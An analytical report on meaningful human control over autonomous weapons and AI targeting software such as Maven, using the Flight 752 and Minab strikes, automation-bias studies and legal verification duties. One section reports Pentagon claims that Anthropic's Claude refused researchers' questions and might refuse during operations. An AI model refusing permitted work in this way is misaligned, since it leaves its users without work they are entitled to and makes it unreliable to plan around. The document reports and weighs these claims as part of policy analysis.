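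Later that year Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) gave the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop but controls very little. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) likewise told delegates in Geneva that pressing a button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" is not substantive human control.

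The phrase "meaningful human control" spread before people agreed on what it meant. Just Security warned that without a definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase". UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, noted that people might mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over individual attacks. The difference matters because an officer who can switch off a missile battery has some control over the system, even if she never sees the track it is about to attack.

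### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply the missing theory. They start from an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose severe phobia keeps him indoors, even when he sees an excellent reason to go out, lacks this kind of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its software and its operators as one decision-making process and ask the same questions about it, which leads them to two conditions they call tracking and tracing.

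Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The test is what would happen if the facts were different. For example, a method of checking a target for children passes if it would report children when they are present but not when they are absent.

A system can give correct answers and still fail this test. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. The radar network described earlier had a similar defect, because it had learned to associate vehicles with the ground around them. A commander wants to strike a vehicle because it is military, and software that responds to the ground is not tracking that reason.

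Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands both what it can do and that others may justifiably blame him or her for its effects. That person does not have to be at the controls. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Similarly, responsibility for a strike can trace back to a commander who chose the weapon, or to a designer.

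The tracing condition requires at least one person to understand both what a weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Nobody meets this condition if programmers know the weapon's limits but think its use is the army's business, while commanders accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what it can do. The result is a responsibility gap, which *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes as a situation in which no moral agent is responsible.

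An attack can be under human control in this sense and still be wrong. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, and is culpable because of that control. The theory also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. They could be the operator's, the designer's or the legislature's, which can conflict.

### The American and Geneva wording

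American policy refers to judgement instead of control. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the circumstances. Human Rights Watch thought the department had missed an opportunity to clarify the phrase when it revised the directive in 2023. Breaking Defense quoted an official as saying that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

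Other provisions are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input. Trained operators must be able to understand the display and see the system's status, and they must have clear procedures for switching functions off. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, with exemptions for some supervised defensive systems.

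The directive, the best-known American rule on human judgement, excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". On a plain reading, this leaves out software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. The directive therefore seems not to cover the software that handled the outdated record for Minab, though the law of war still applies to people who use such software.

The directive is due for revision. President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it. That period ended in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee approved its own draft law five days after the memorandum. The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds several requirements:

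- operators must be able to supervise the system and to intervene in or end an attack
- a fail-safe must let them take manual control
- controllers must receive adequate monitoring data
- the system must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets

The committee also wants a register of failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Liang was unsure whether the Senate draft would pass Congress. Of these requirements, the records would help investigators most, because the lack of them is a main reason the causes of earlier strikes are still disputed.

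The Geneva draft text uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which, like the American wording, lets the required human role vary with the circumstances. The word "control" adds to "judgement" because a person can judge a target carefully, launch a drone without a radio link, and then be unable to act on new information. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reported that in January 2026 the chair moved the phrase from a part of the draft about existing law to one about duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move makes it easier to read the phrase as a separate duty. Some participants still found it too weak and wanted the text to say that people must always keep judgement and control over a weapon's critical functions.

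### Conditions that an investigator can check

Although none of these phrases specifies what an investigator should look for after a strike, the requirements behind them, from Article 36's list to the directive's rules on displays, suggest seven conditions that evidence can confirm or rule out.

| Condition | Question for the investigator |
|---|---|
| Correct information | Did the person have accurate and current evidence of what the target was? |
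| Time | Could the person examine that evidence and ask for more before the attack? |
| Understanding of the system | Did the person know what the system could detect and how it tends to fail? |
| Authority to refuse | Could the person reject the target without a superior's permission? |
| A working way to stop | Would an order to stop have reached the weapon in time? |
| Limits on area and duration | Were the facts the person had judged still true where and when the weapon struck? |
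| Limits on target type | Could a civilian object fit the description of the target? |

A person who meets one condition can still fail because another is missing. An analyst with a whole day to study a target may confidently approve the wrong one if the record is false, and an operator with perfect information is not much better off with only three seconds to use it.

The limits on area, duration and target type matter most when nobody can watch the weapon after launch. Article 36 discusses artillery shells with sensors that search a patch of ground for a signal such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might also match. If the patch is small and the search is brief, the commander can reasonably know what is there and so keep some control over what the shell hits.

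That knowledge can go out of date quickly. If a commander has confirmed that an area contains no civilian vehicles, and one enters at random every 30 minutes on average, the chance that at least one has entered after t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/30). That chance is 28% for a weapon that searches for 10 minutes and 98% for one that searches for two hours. The commander's check was equally careful in both cases, but by the end of the two-hour search it is almost no guide to what the weapon will find.

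### What was missing in Tehran and Minab

| Condition | Flight 752 | Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Correct information | Missing: the display was apparently misaligned | Missing: the record was out of date |
| Time | Very short: 43 seconds from detection to launch | Unclear: planners had days for more than 1,000 targets |
| Understanding of the system | Doubtful: the operator apparently did not notice the misalignment | Doubtful: some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old data |
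| Authority to refuse | Present: he had no permission to fire | Present in normal procedure |
| A working way to stop | Probably present for 17 seconds | Unknown |
| Limits on area and duration | Weak: the launcher stood near a busy airport's departure route | Missing: the building had changed years earlier |
| Limits on target type | Weak: the screen probably showed airliners and missiles as similar icons | Depended on the outdated record |

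In both cases the clearest failure was in the information people had. The operator near Tehran could have held his fire, and reviewers of the Minab target could normally have rejected it, but they apparently saw no reason to. A stronger right to refuse would therefore have achieved little. A list of departing flights in the launcher, or a recent image of the school with a warning attached, would have given them a reason to refuse.

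The process behind the Minab strike failed the tracking test because it did not respond to the one fact that should have stopped the strike, which was that the building was no longer part of the base. If the building had still been part of the base, the record would have been the same and so, as far as anyone knows, would the approvals. Flight 752 is less clear-cut, because the misalignment should not have hidden the airliner's climb. Either the display did not show the climb clearly or the operator did not act on it.

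Minab also resembles the responsibility gap described above. The intelligence officers, the users of Maven and the company that built it could each believe that checking old data was someone else's job. A process with many human reviewers can therefore lack one who understands the whole of it, though someone may still be legally responsible.

### The argument from error

The most common argument for requiring human control is that it prevents mistakes. It has three premises and a conclusion:

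1. Telling lawful targets from protected ones requires judgement of context.
2. Machines do not make this judgement reliably.
3. A properly placed person does.
4. Therefore such a person must decide.

A strike requires somebody to judge its context, though not always at the moment of firing. A missile diving towards a warship is a threat whatever else is going on, and the British doctrine note of 2011 described some autonomous operation as probably already achievable against easily distinguished targets in uncluttered surroundings. In such cases, somebody has judged the context in advance by deciding that nothing harmless will look like the target. That judgement was wrong for the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003. The law also makes context hard to avoid, because an object's status can change, as when soldiers borrow a bus, and because, as Article 36 notes, no formula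 gives the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive.

A more serious objection is that machines improve. The British note predicted that the necessary artificial intelligence would arrive in "less than 15 years", a period that ends in 2026. Recognition software has advanced a great deal since 2011, and the limits of today's machines cannot justify a permanent rule. Supporters of human control can reply that anyone who wants to use such a weapon should first prove that it is reliable in the conditions where it will fight. The makers and users of the searching drones described earlier have not published how often the drones attack the wrong object. The lack of evidence is a good reason to require a human decision now, but by the same reasoning the requirement could lapse for a particular kind of target if someone produced the evidence.

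People also have a poor record of identifying targets, as the earlier air-defence errors show. Supporters of human control usually reply that those crews lacked information, time or a working link to someone who knew more. That is often true, but the argument can become circular. If every mistake is taken as proof that the person was badly placed, no evidence could count against the claim that well-placed people catch wrong targets. The Vincennes is hard to explain this way, because the captain's adviser had the correct altitude on his console and still passed on the false report. Supporters need to state the conditions beforehand and then measure how often people working under them catch a wrong target.

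Even if all three premises are true, they may not justify so strong a conclusion. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, argue that supporters of a ban underestimate how much the existing law of armed conflict will constrain autonomous weapons. On this view, a commander who sends a weapon into a town where it cannot recognise civilians already breaks the law, and a separate rule about human control adds little. Article 36 answers that existing law does not explicitly require human control over each attack. The British note supports this answer, because under its interpretation the same law permits an aircraft to attack without a human decision.

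Scholars also disagree about when the person must decide. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that an operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda thinks that commanders can keep enough control by following NATO's targeting procedures, which should confine a weapon to situations where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that current procedures are enough. Before each use, a commander would have to consider the weapon's range and accuracy, the chance of civilians in the area, the risk of hacking, the training of the operators and whether anyone could switch the weapon off, and would need knowledge that an order to consider these things does not provide.

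The argument from error supports a position between these two, in which a person decides close enough to the attack that the facts behind the decision are still true when it happens. That might mean deciding an hour before an attack on a warship in open sea, but only a few seconds before one on a road used by civilians.

### The argument from dignity

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even to one that never made a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and Asaro helped develop this argument. They hold that a human being must weigh the decision to take a life, and that a machine matching sensor readings to a profile does not do this. Article 36 asks whether it is consistent with human dignity to base decisions to kill on broad parameters "applied mechanically without deliberative decision". According to Santoni de Sio and van den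 Hoven, the Holy See has also held that such weapons are wrong in principle, however advanced they become.

Article 36 cites a 2013 survey of 1,000 Americans in which 55% opposed autonomous weapons, with the highest opposition among active-duty troops. The figure does not show how many opponents were concerned about dignity and how many only expected the weapons to make mistakes.

The argument applies to weapons that attack people and has little bearing on a munition that destroys an unattended radar. It may also apply to some software that is not an autonomous weapon, such as Lavender, because an officer who approves a name from it in 20 seconds has hardly deliberated about whether that person should die.

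Critics of the dignity argument compare autonomous weapons with those that armies already use. A gunner who fires a shell at a map reference has not considered the individuals standing there, and the critics see no clear reason why those deaths are more dignified. A defender can answer that the gunner at least chose that place and moment, or that such shelling is wrong for the same reason. Critics can also deny that the machine decides anything in the moral sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people do not lose their responsibility merely by delegating part of a decision to a machine. On that view, the commander kills, using a complicated weapon.

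The dignity argument is hardest to defend when an autonomous weapon would save lives. Suppose a piloted weapon would kill ten civilians in a battle and an autonomous one would kill six. Someone who rejects the autonomous weapon on grounds of dignity has to accept the deaths of four more people, who also have dignity. A defender may reply that some acts are wrong however many lives they save, as many people believe about torture. Anyone who does not already believe that is unlikely to find the dignity argument decisive. The argument is most persuasive against weapons that select people by a profile, in cases where an army could use a piloted weapon instead without killing more civilians.

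### Anthropic's limits and the Pentagon's objection

In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a contract dispute that was partly about the reliability of machines. Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven, had held a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million since July 2025. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered a new policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Liang. Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

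In *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, Harris and Cho quote Anthropic's reasons for opposing two uses of Claude. The company did not believe that today's most advanced models were "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and said this use would endanger American troops and civilians. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. The weapons restriction was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, but it would not have barred Claude from targeting support software, where a person approves the attack.

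The Pentagon did not want to depend on a supplier that could rule out military operations. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the evidence the Pentagon gave in court. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. Officials feared that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during active operations.

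A model that refuses unexpectedly is dangerous in combat because its user cannot plan for the refusal. But a contractual ban on autonomous weapons is known beforehand, so a commander can choose another system. The Pentagon can reply that somebody has to interpret the contract, and that Anthropic's objection to a particular operation showed how a supplier might do so at a bad moment. The tracking condition left open this question of whose reasons a system should follow.

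On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In March the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to exclude Anthropic's products from military contracts. The Pentagon still used Claude in the war.

The courts have split over the two designations. In August a federal judge in California blocked one, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about the use of AI (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority held that the second law does not require hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought that it does.

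The government's evidence had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had resolved the earlier refusals and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court still thought it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

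Anthropic asked the court in October to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court appears not to have ruled on that request by 20 November, when Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" and that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions would be much broader than the two exceptions the company had described in February.

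## Whether people or further automation would catch the mistakes

A person with the information, time and authority to stop an attack can still accept a machine's wrong answer. The tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it is called automation bias. Since the strike on the school in Minab, the US military has added more automatic checks to its targeting software. Whether these checks will prevent similar mistakes depends partly on how reviewers respond to them.

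### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias can lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on a wrong recommendation. The Patriot crew made one in 2003 when it fired at a British Tornado that its software had classified as a missile. Automation bias can also lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. Staff at US Central Command made one if, as officials have said, they relied on the Maven targeting system to flag old intelligence.

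In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers without the computer did better at monitoring. Those who had it missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong recommendations even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

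People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew, they say, rejected correct information from the ship's Aegis combat system. The official investigation only partly supports this. The crew seems to have misread or overlooked the data, and there is little sign that they distrusted the computers.

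### Experiments on identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to answer.

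After answering, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer. The experimenters told them it came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst that had either been extensively tested or was still in testing. They chose at random whether the recommendation was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice and kept their first answer.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. It was about 20% for people with the least background, peaked at 25% for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand.

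These differences are small, and changing an answer is not in itself a sign of bias. Participants got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. When the adviser was extensively tested, they followed the human more often than the algorithm.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias by how often participants switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. They counted only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could have seen the right answer.

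| | Cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Wrong AI advice followed, as a share of rounds with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 4.4% to 12.1% | 15.0% to 21.3% |

The last estimate is more useful because it leaves out rounds in which the advice was right. It probably still understates the effect, because it apparently includes rounds in which the participant's first answer was already wrong, so there was no correct answer to overturn. If first answers were as accurate as they were in practice, wrong advice overturned a correct answer about 11% of the time among cadets and 35% among the public.

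The experiment is weaker evidence of algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they followed wrong advice. But 236 cadets would have had about 524 easier rounds with AI advice, so the paper's count of 516 seems to include nearly all of them, even those in which the participant already agreed with the advice and had no reason to switch.

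The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when they were told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made almost no difference to comparable members of the public. Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain why the cadets did better, but say they cannot prove this. The cadets might also have been more confident in their own answers, although the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

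### How far the results apply to combat

The experiments suggest that some future officers will make avoidable errors by following a machine. The percentages cannot be applied to real strikes because combat conditions differ from those in the experiments. Some of the differences would make automation bias worse, and others would make it milder.

One reason to expect worse results in combat is that real software is usually right. The experimenters gave wrong advice about half the time, while an officer using a good system may see hundreds of correct recommendations before a wrong one. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with those whose accuracy varied. Improving the software can therefore make its remaining mistakes harder for people to catch.

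Whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment may also matter. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, but a Maven user can see a box around a possible target before forming any opinion of it, which may make it harder to judge the object independently. Neither experiment compared the two orders.

However, professionals may be more careful than volunteers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of the studies it collected and none in four others. Five of the nine recruited people from an online marketplace for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. In studies where experts did their own kind of work, evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The cadets had little at stake either, since they received a bonus of 0.1% of their course points for completing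 the survey.

The experiments' task, matching the shape of a wing in ten seconds, is fairly close to what an air-defence crew might do. It is less like reviewing a building, which involves old records, several reviewers and commanders' instructions, none of which the experiments included. The experiments also could not detect errors of omission, the kind officials described at Minab. Kahn and colleagues add that if people trust software too much because they are following an armed force's procedures, the resulting errors come from its leadership, not from an operator's bias.

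### How much time reviewers have

Central Command says that AI gives people more time to check targets. Its spokesman said in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) that the software screens incoming data so that analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification. The time they have depends on the number of targets, the number of review teams and how early the teams start.

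If one team had spent the first day of the Iran war reviewing all 1,000 targets struck that day, it would have had about 86 seconds for each, and ten teams would have had about 14 minutes. The table also gives the times for a hypothetical review that starts five days before the attack and for a rate of 340 targets a day, roughly the average over the first 38 days according to the White House count reported by Klare. All the times are calculated for teams working around the clock.

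| Review teams | 1,000 targets in one day | 340 targets a day | 1,000 targets over five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 4 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 42 minutes | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 40 | 58 minutes | 2 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 48 minutes |

An analyst with 86 seconds per target could do little more than read the file, while one with 14 minutes could compare two satellite images or search the internet for a place name. An armed force would need about 125 teams working eight-hour shifts to spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets in one day.

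These figures are averages and don't measure what reviewers did. A radar station in the desert also needs less attention than a building in a town. Reports of very short reviews in other wars are disputed. Kahn and colleagues think the claim that Israeli officers had only seconds to check names from the Lavender database was "likely incorrect", and that the errors reflected the level of confidence their commanders accepted. But both explanations could be true, since commanders can accept a low level of confidence and also allow little time for checks.

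Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at new evidence. American analysts reviewed the building in Minab several times over the years without correcting its record. In March, more than 120 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether a person had verified the target (Military Times, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, 2026). The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Even if he is right, that person may have approved the target without verifying it.

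### The case for more automation

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for years that machines could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he points out that an uncrewed weapon does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when a target is uncertain, even if waiting means the enemy destroys it. It has no fear or anger to distort its judgement, and it can combine information from more sources than a person can in the same time.

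Arkin also argues that machines need not be prone to scenario fulfilment, which he illustrates with the Vincennes. He claims only that machines could make fewer mistakes than people. He has supported a moratorium on autonomous weapons until they reach that standard.

The argument is strongest where soldiers fire early to protect themselves, as they did at American checkpoints in Iraq. A machine at the checkpoint could let a speeding car come closer before firing, which would leave time to see that the driver was not attacking. This would save lives only if commanders were willing to lose the machine. People also choose the machine's firing threshold, and they can set it low out of fear or because the equipment is expensive. In air defence, waiting can endanger the people the battery protects, even if the battery has no crew.

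Automation might have helped in a different way at Minab, where the problem was an outdated record with no obvious connection to fear. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made the same error, because it can examine far more satellite images and web pages than human analysts can. The school had its own website and was active on social media. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing any discrepancy.

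Such a check would be valuable because software can apply it to every record and leave the difficult cases to people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the software flags 18 of them along with 49 of the 980 correct records. Ten teams working for 24 hours could then spend about three and a half hours on each of the 67 flagged records, instead of 14 minutes on each of the 1,000.

The claim that software would have exposed the error at Minab is plausible but relies on hindsight. Anyone who knows the building was a school knows which images to compare and what to look for. Before the strike, software would have had to flag this building without flagging every base that had built a new wall. Nobody has published a test of how often it would succeed. Someone would also have had to act on the warning, and officials reportedly ignored other alerts about outdated intelligence before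 the strike.

### What Central Command changed after Minab

Central Command has since adopted some of these ideas. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more public information about civilian activity around targets and strengthened its procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

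Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, told CBS News that the company had built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". According to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*, he rejected Bloomberg's report that staff had relied too much on Maven, and he said human error probably caused the strike. If he is right, the added checks could still catch that kind of mistake.

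Even with the changes, Maven cannot correct the military's main intelligence databases, so a person still has to update the record after the software flags an error. If no one does, the same error can reappear in a later plan or mislead someone who uses the database without Maven. Central Command has not published figures showing how many wrong records the new checks have found or missed.

Sankar also said that one person could now do in four hours what had taken 50 people two weeks. With 40-hour weeks, that would reduce 4,000 hours of work to four. A command could use the time saved to check targets more carefully or to plan more strikes. With one person looking at the evidence instead of 50, there would also be fewer chances for somebody to notice a mistake.

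### Shared errors and relaxed reviewers

An automatic check cannot correct an error that is also in its own data. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, argues that AI lets bad data produce bad results "at unprecedented speed and scale" and can amplify confirmation bias, the habit of interpreting new facts to fit an existing belief. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that the main problem at Minab was the amplification of existing failures, not necessarily a new error by AI.

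Reviewers may also be less careful when they know that software has already checked a target. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, and that careful reviewers without software would find 10 of them. Now suppose that, with the software, reviewers examine only the records it flags and resolve all of those correctly.

| Type of check | Wrong records found | Wrong records left |
|---|---|---|
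| Careful people, no software | 10 | 10 |
| Software with fresh, independent data; people relax | 18 | 2 |
| Software that relies on the same old records; people relax | 6 | 14 |

In this example, good software more than makes up for careless reviewers, so automation bias alone is not a reason to reject the software. But software that shares the reviewers' outdated information leaves more errors than using no software. A commander who adds an automatic check therefore needs to know how many errors it finds and whether people are still looking for the ones it misses.

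### More strikes can mean more mistakes

Software that makes each strike more accurate can still increase the total number of mistakes by making more strikes possible. The expected number of mistaken strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. An armed force that carries out 1,000 strikes with an error rate of 2% would expect 20 mistaken strikes. If software halved the error rate to 1% but tripled the number of strikes to 3,000, the force would expect 30.

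Supporters of automation can reply that extra strikes may shorten a war or replace less accurate attacks, such as shelling. If so, the fair comparison is between all the harm in a war with the software and all the harm without it. The objection is reasonable, but it needs evidence that the extra strikes have either effect.

Some of the little evidence available comes from Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven's image-recognition software in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises an investigation by Airwars and The Intercept that compared the two years before the introduction with the two years after.

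| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

If deaths per strike had stayed the same, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

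These figures do not show that Maven caused the increase. Shortly before Maven's introduction, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet the earlier standard of near certainty. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and the deaths include bystanders as well as people whom US forces misidentified. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, concludes only that there is no evidence that the software reduced harm.

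Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. According to Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the software detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle that people might never have noticed without it, and people then wrongly concluded that the vehicle was a threat.

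### Jack Shanahan's criticism

Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of Project Maven, blames commanders more than software for the failure at Minab. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder. He said targeting had withered as a career field over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

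Shanahan also sees a danger in the software, which he described to Albergotti as the risk of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review". His warning carries some weight because he helped bring AI into American targeting and does not oppose it in general. But he had retired before the strike, so his comments are better evidence about the profession than about what happened at Minab.

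If Shanahan is right about the shortage of experts, automatic checks will not be enough. When software flags 67 suspicious records, they still have to be reviewed by analysts who can tell a school from a barracks and have the authority to remove a target. An armed force that uses the software to justify employing fewer analysts could end up with more warnings than the remaining analysts can investigate.

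### Design choices that the evidence favours

The best-supported choice is to give each check its own source of information. A second review of the same data repeats the same errors, as the misaligned display near Tehran and the old record at Minab illustrate. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs against automation bias encourage people to question the software's output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations of that output can increase misplaced trust. The evidence for independent sources is fairly strong, although it comes from probability, past accidents and research on people using AI, not from trials in combat.

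Requiring people to recheck old records is promising but less tested. For example, software could block a target from going forward until a named analyst had compared its record with a recent image. A block would probably work better than a warning, since officials reportedly ignored warnings before Minab. The evidence for this comes mainly from that one case, and tired analysts could still approve an image without studying it. The rule would be easiest to follow in peacetime, when analysts can check old records without delaying an operation.

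Holding fire by default when identification is incomplete makes most sense for buildings. A suspected headquarters will usually still be there tomorrow, so another check does little harm unless the attack depends on surprise. The evidence is more mixed for air defence, where a crew that waits may die. The operator who shot down Flight 752 apparently disobeyed an order. A technical lock could have enforced that order, but it might also have stopped him from firing at a real missile when communications failed.

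Armed forces could also ask reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the software's label. This would make the label less likely to shape what they see, but the experiments with aircraft do not show how much it would help. Armed forces could test this by planting known errors in practice target lists and counting how many of them reviewers catch with each design. The planted errors should be rare, because reviewers who expect frequent mistakes will be more alert than they would be in a real campaign.

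## The legal duty to verify a target and responsibility for mistakes

The laws of war already require attackers to verify their targets, whatever software they use. When an attacker gets a target wrong, other rules determine whether a person has committed a crime and whether a state owes compensation. The shooting down of Flight 752 has tested several of these rules. Iran admits its forces fired, but more than six years later no international court has decided whether Iran broke the law.

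### What attackers must do before they fire

The most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not one. Several states, including Canada and the United Kingdom, declared that "feasible" means practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A missile crew with 30 seconds therefore has to do less to verify a target than a planning staff with five days. But the duty also covers the planners, whose decisions may have left the crew with so little time and no list of departing flights. For fighting at sea or in the air, the article requires "all reasonable precautions", which is slightly looser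 wording.

Under Article 50, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Under Article 52, if there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building, such as a school, for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Neither article specifies how much doubt is enough. Britain declared that only substantial doubt counts, and that the presumption about people does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

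A presumption of this kind cannot restrain an attacker who has no doubts. The reviewers of the school in Minab apparently believed their record, so the school's protection depended on the duty to verify. The UN mission concluded that the United States had breached that duty.

Article 36 requires states to review whether international law would prohibit the use of each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. It is unsettled whether the phrase covers software that only recommends targets. A state that reads it narrowly could review a missile but not the program that proposes its targets. Software also changes after the review, and the article contains no test for when an update makes a weapon new.

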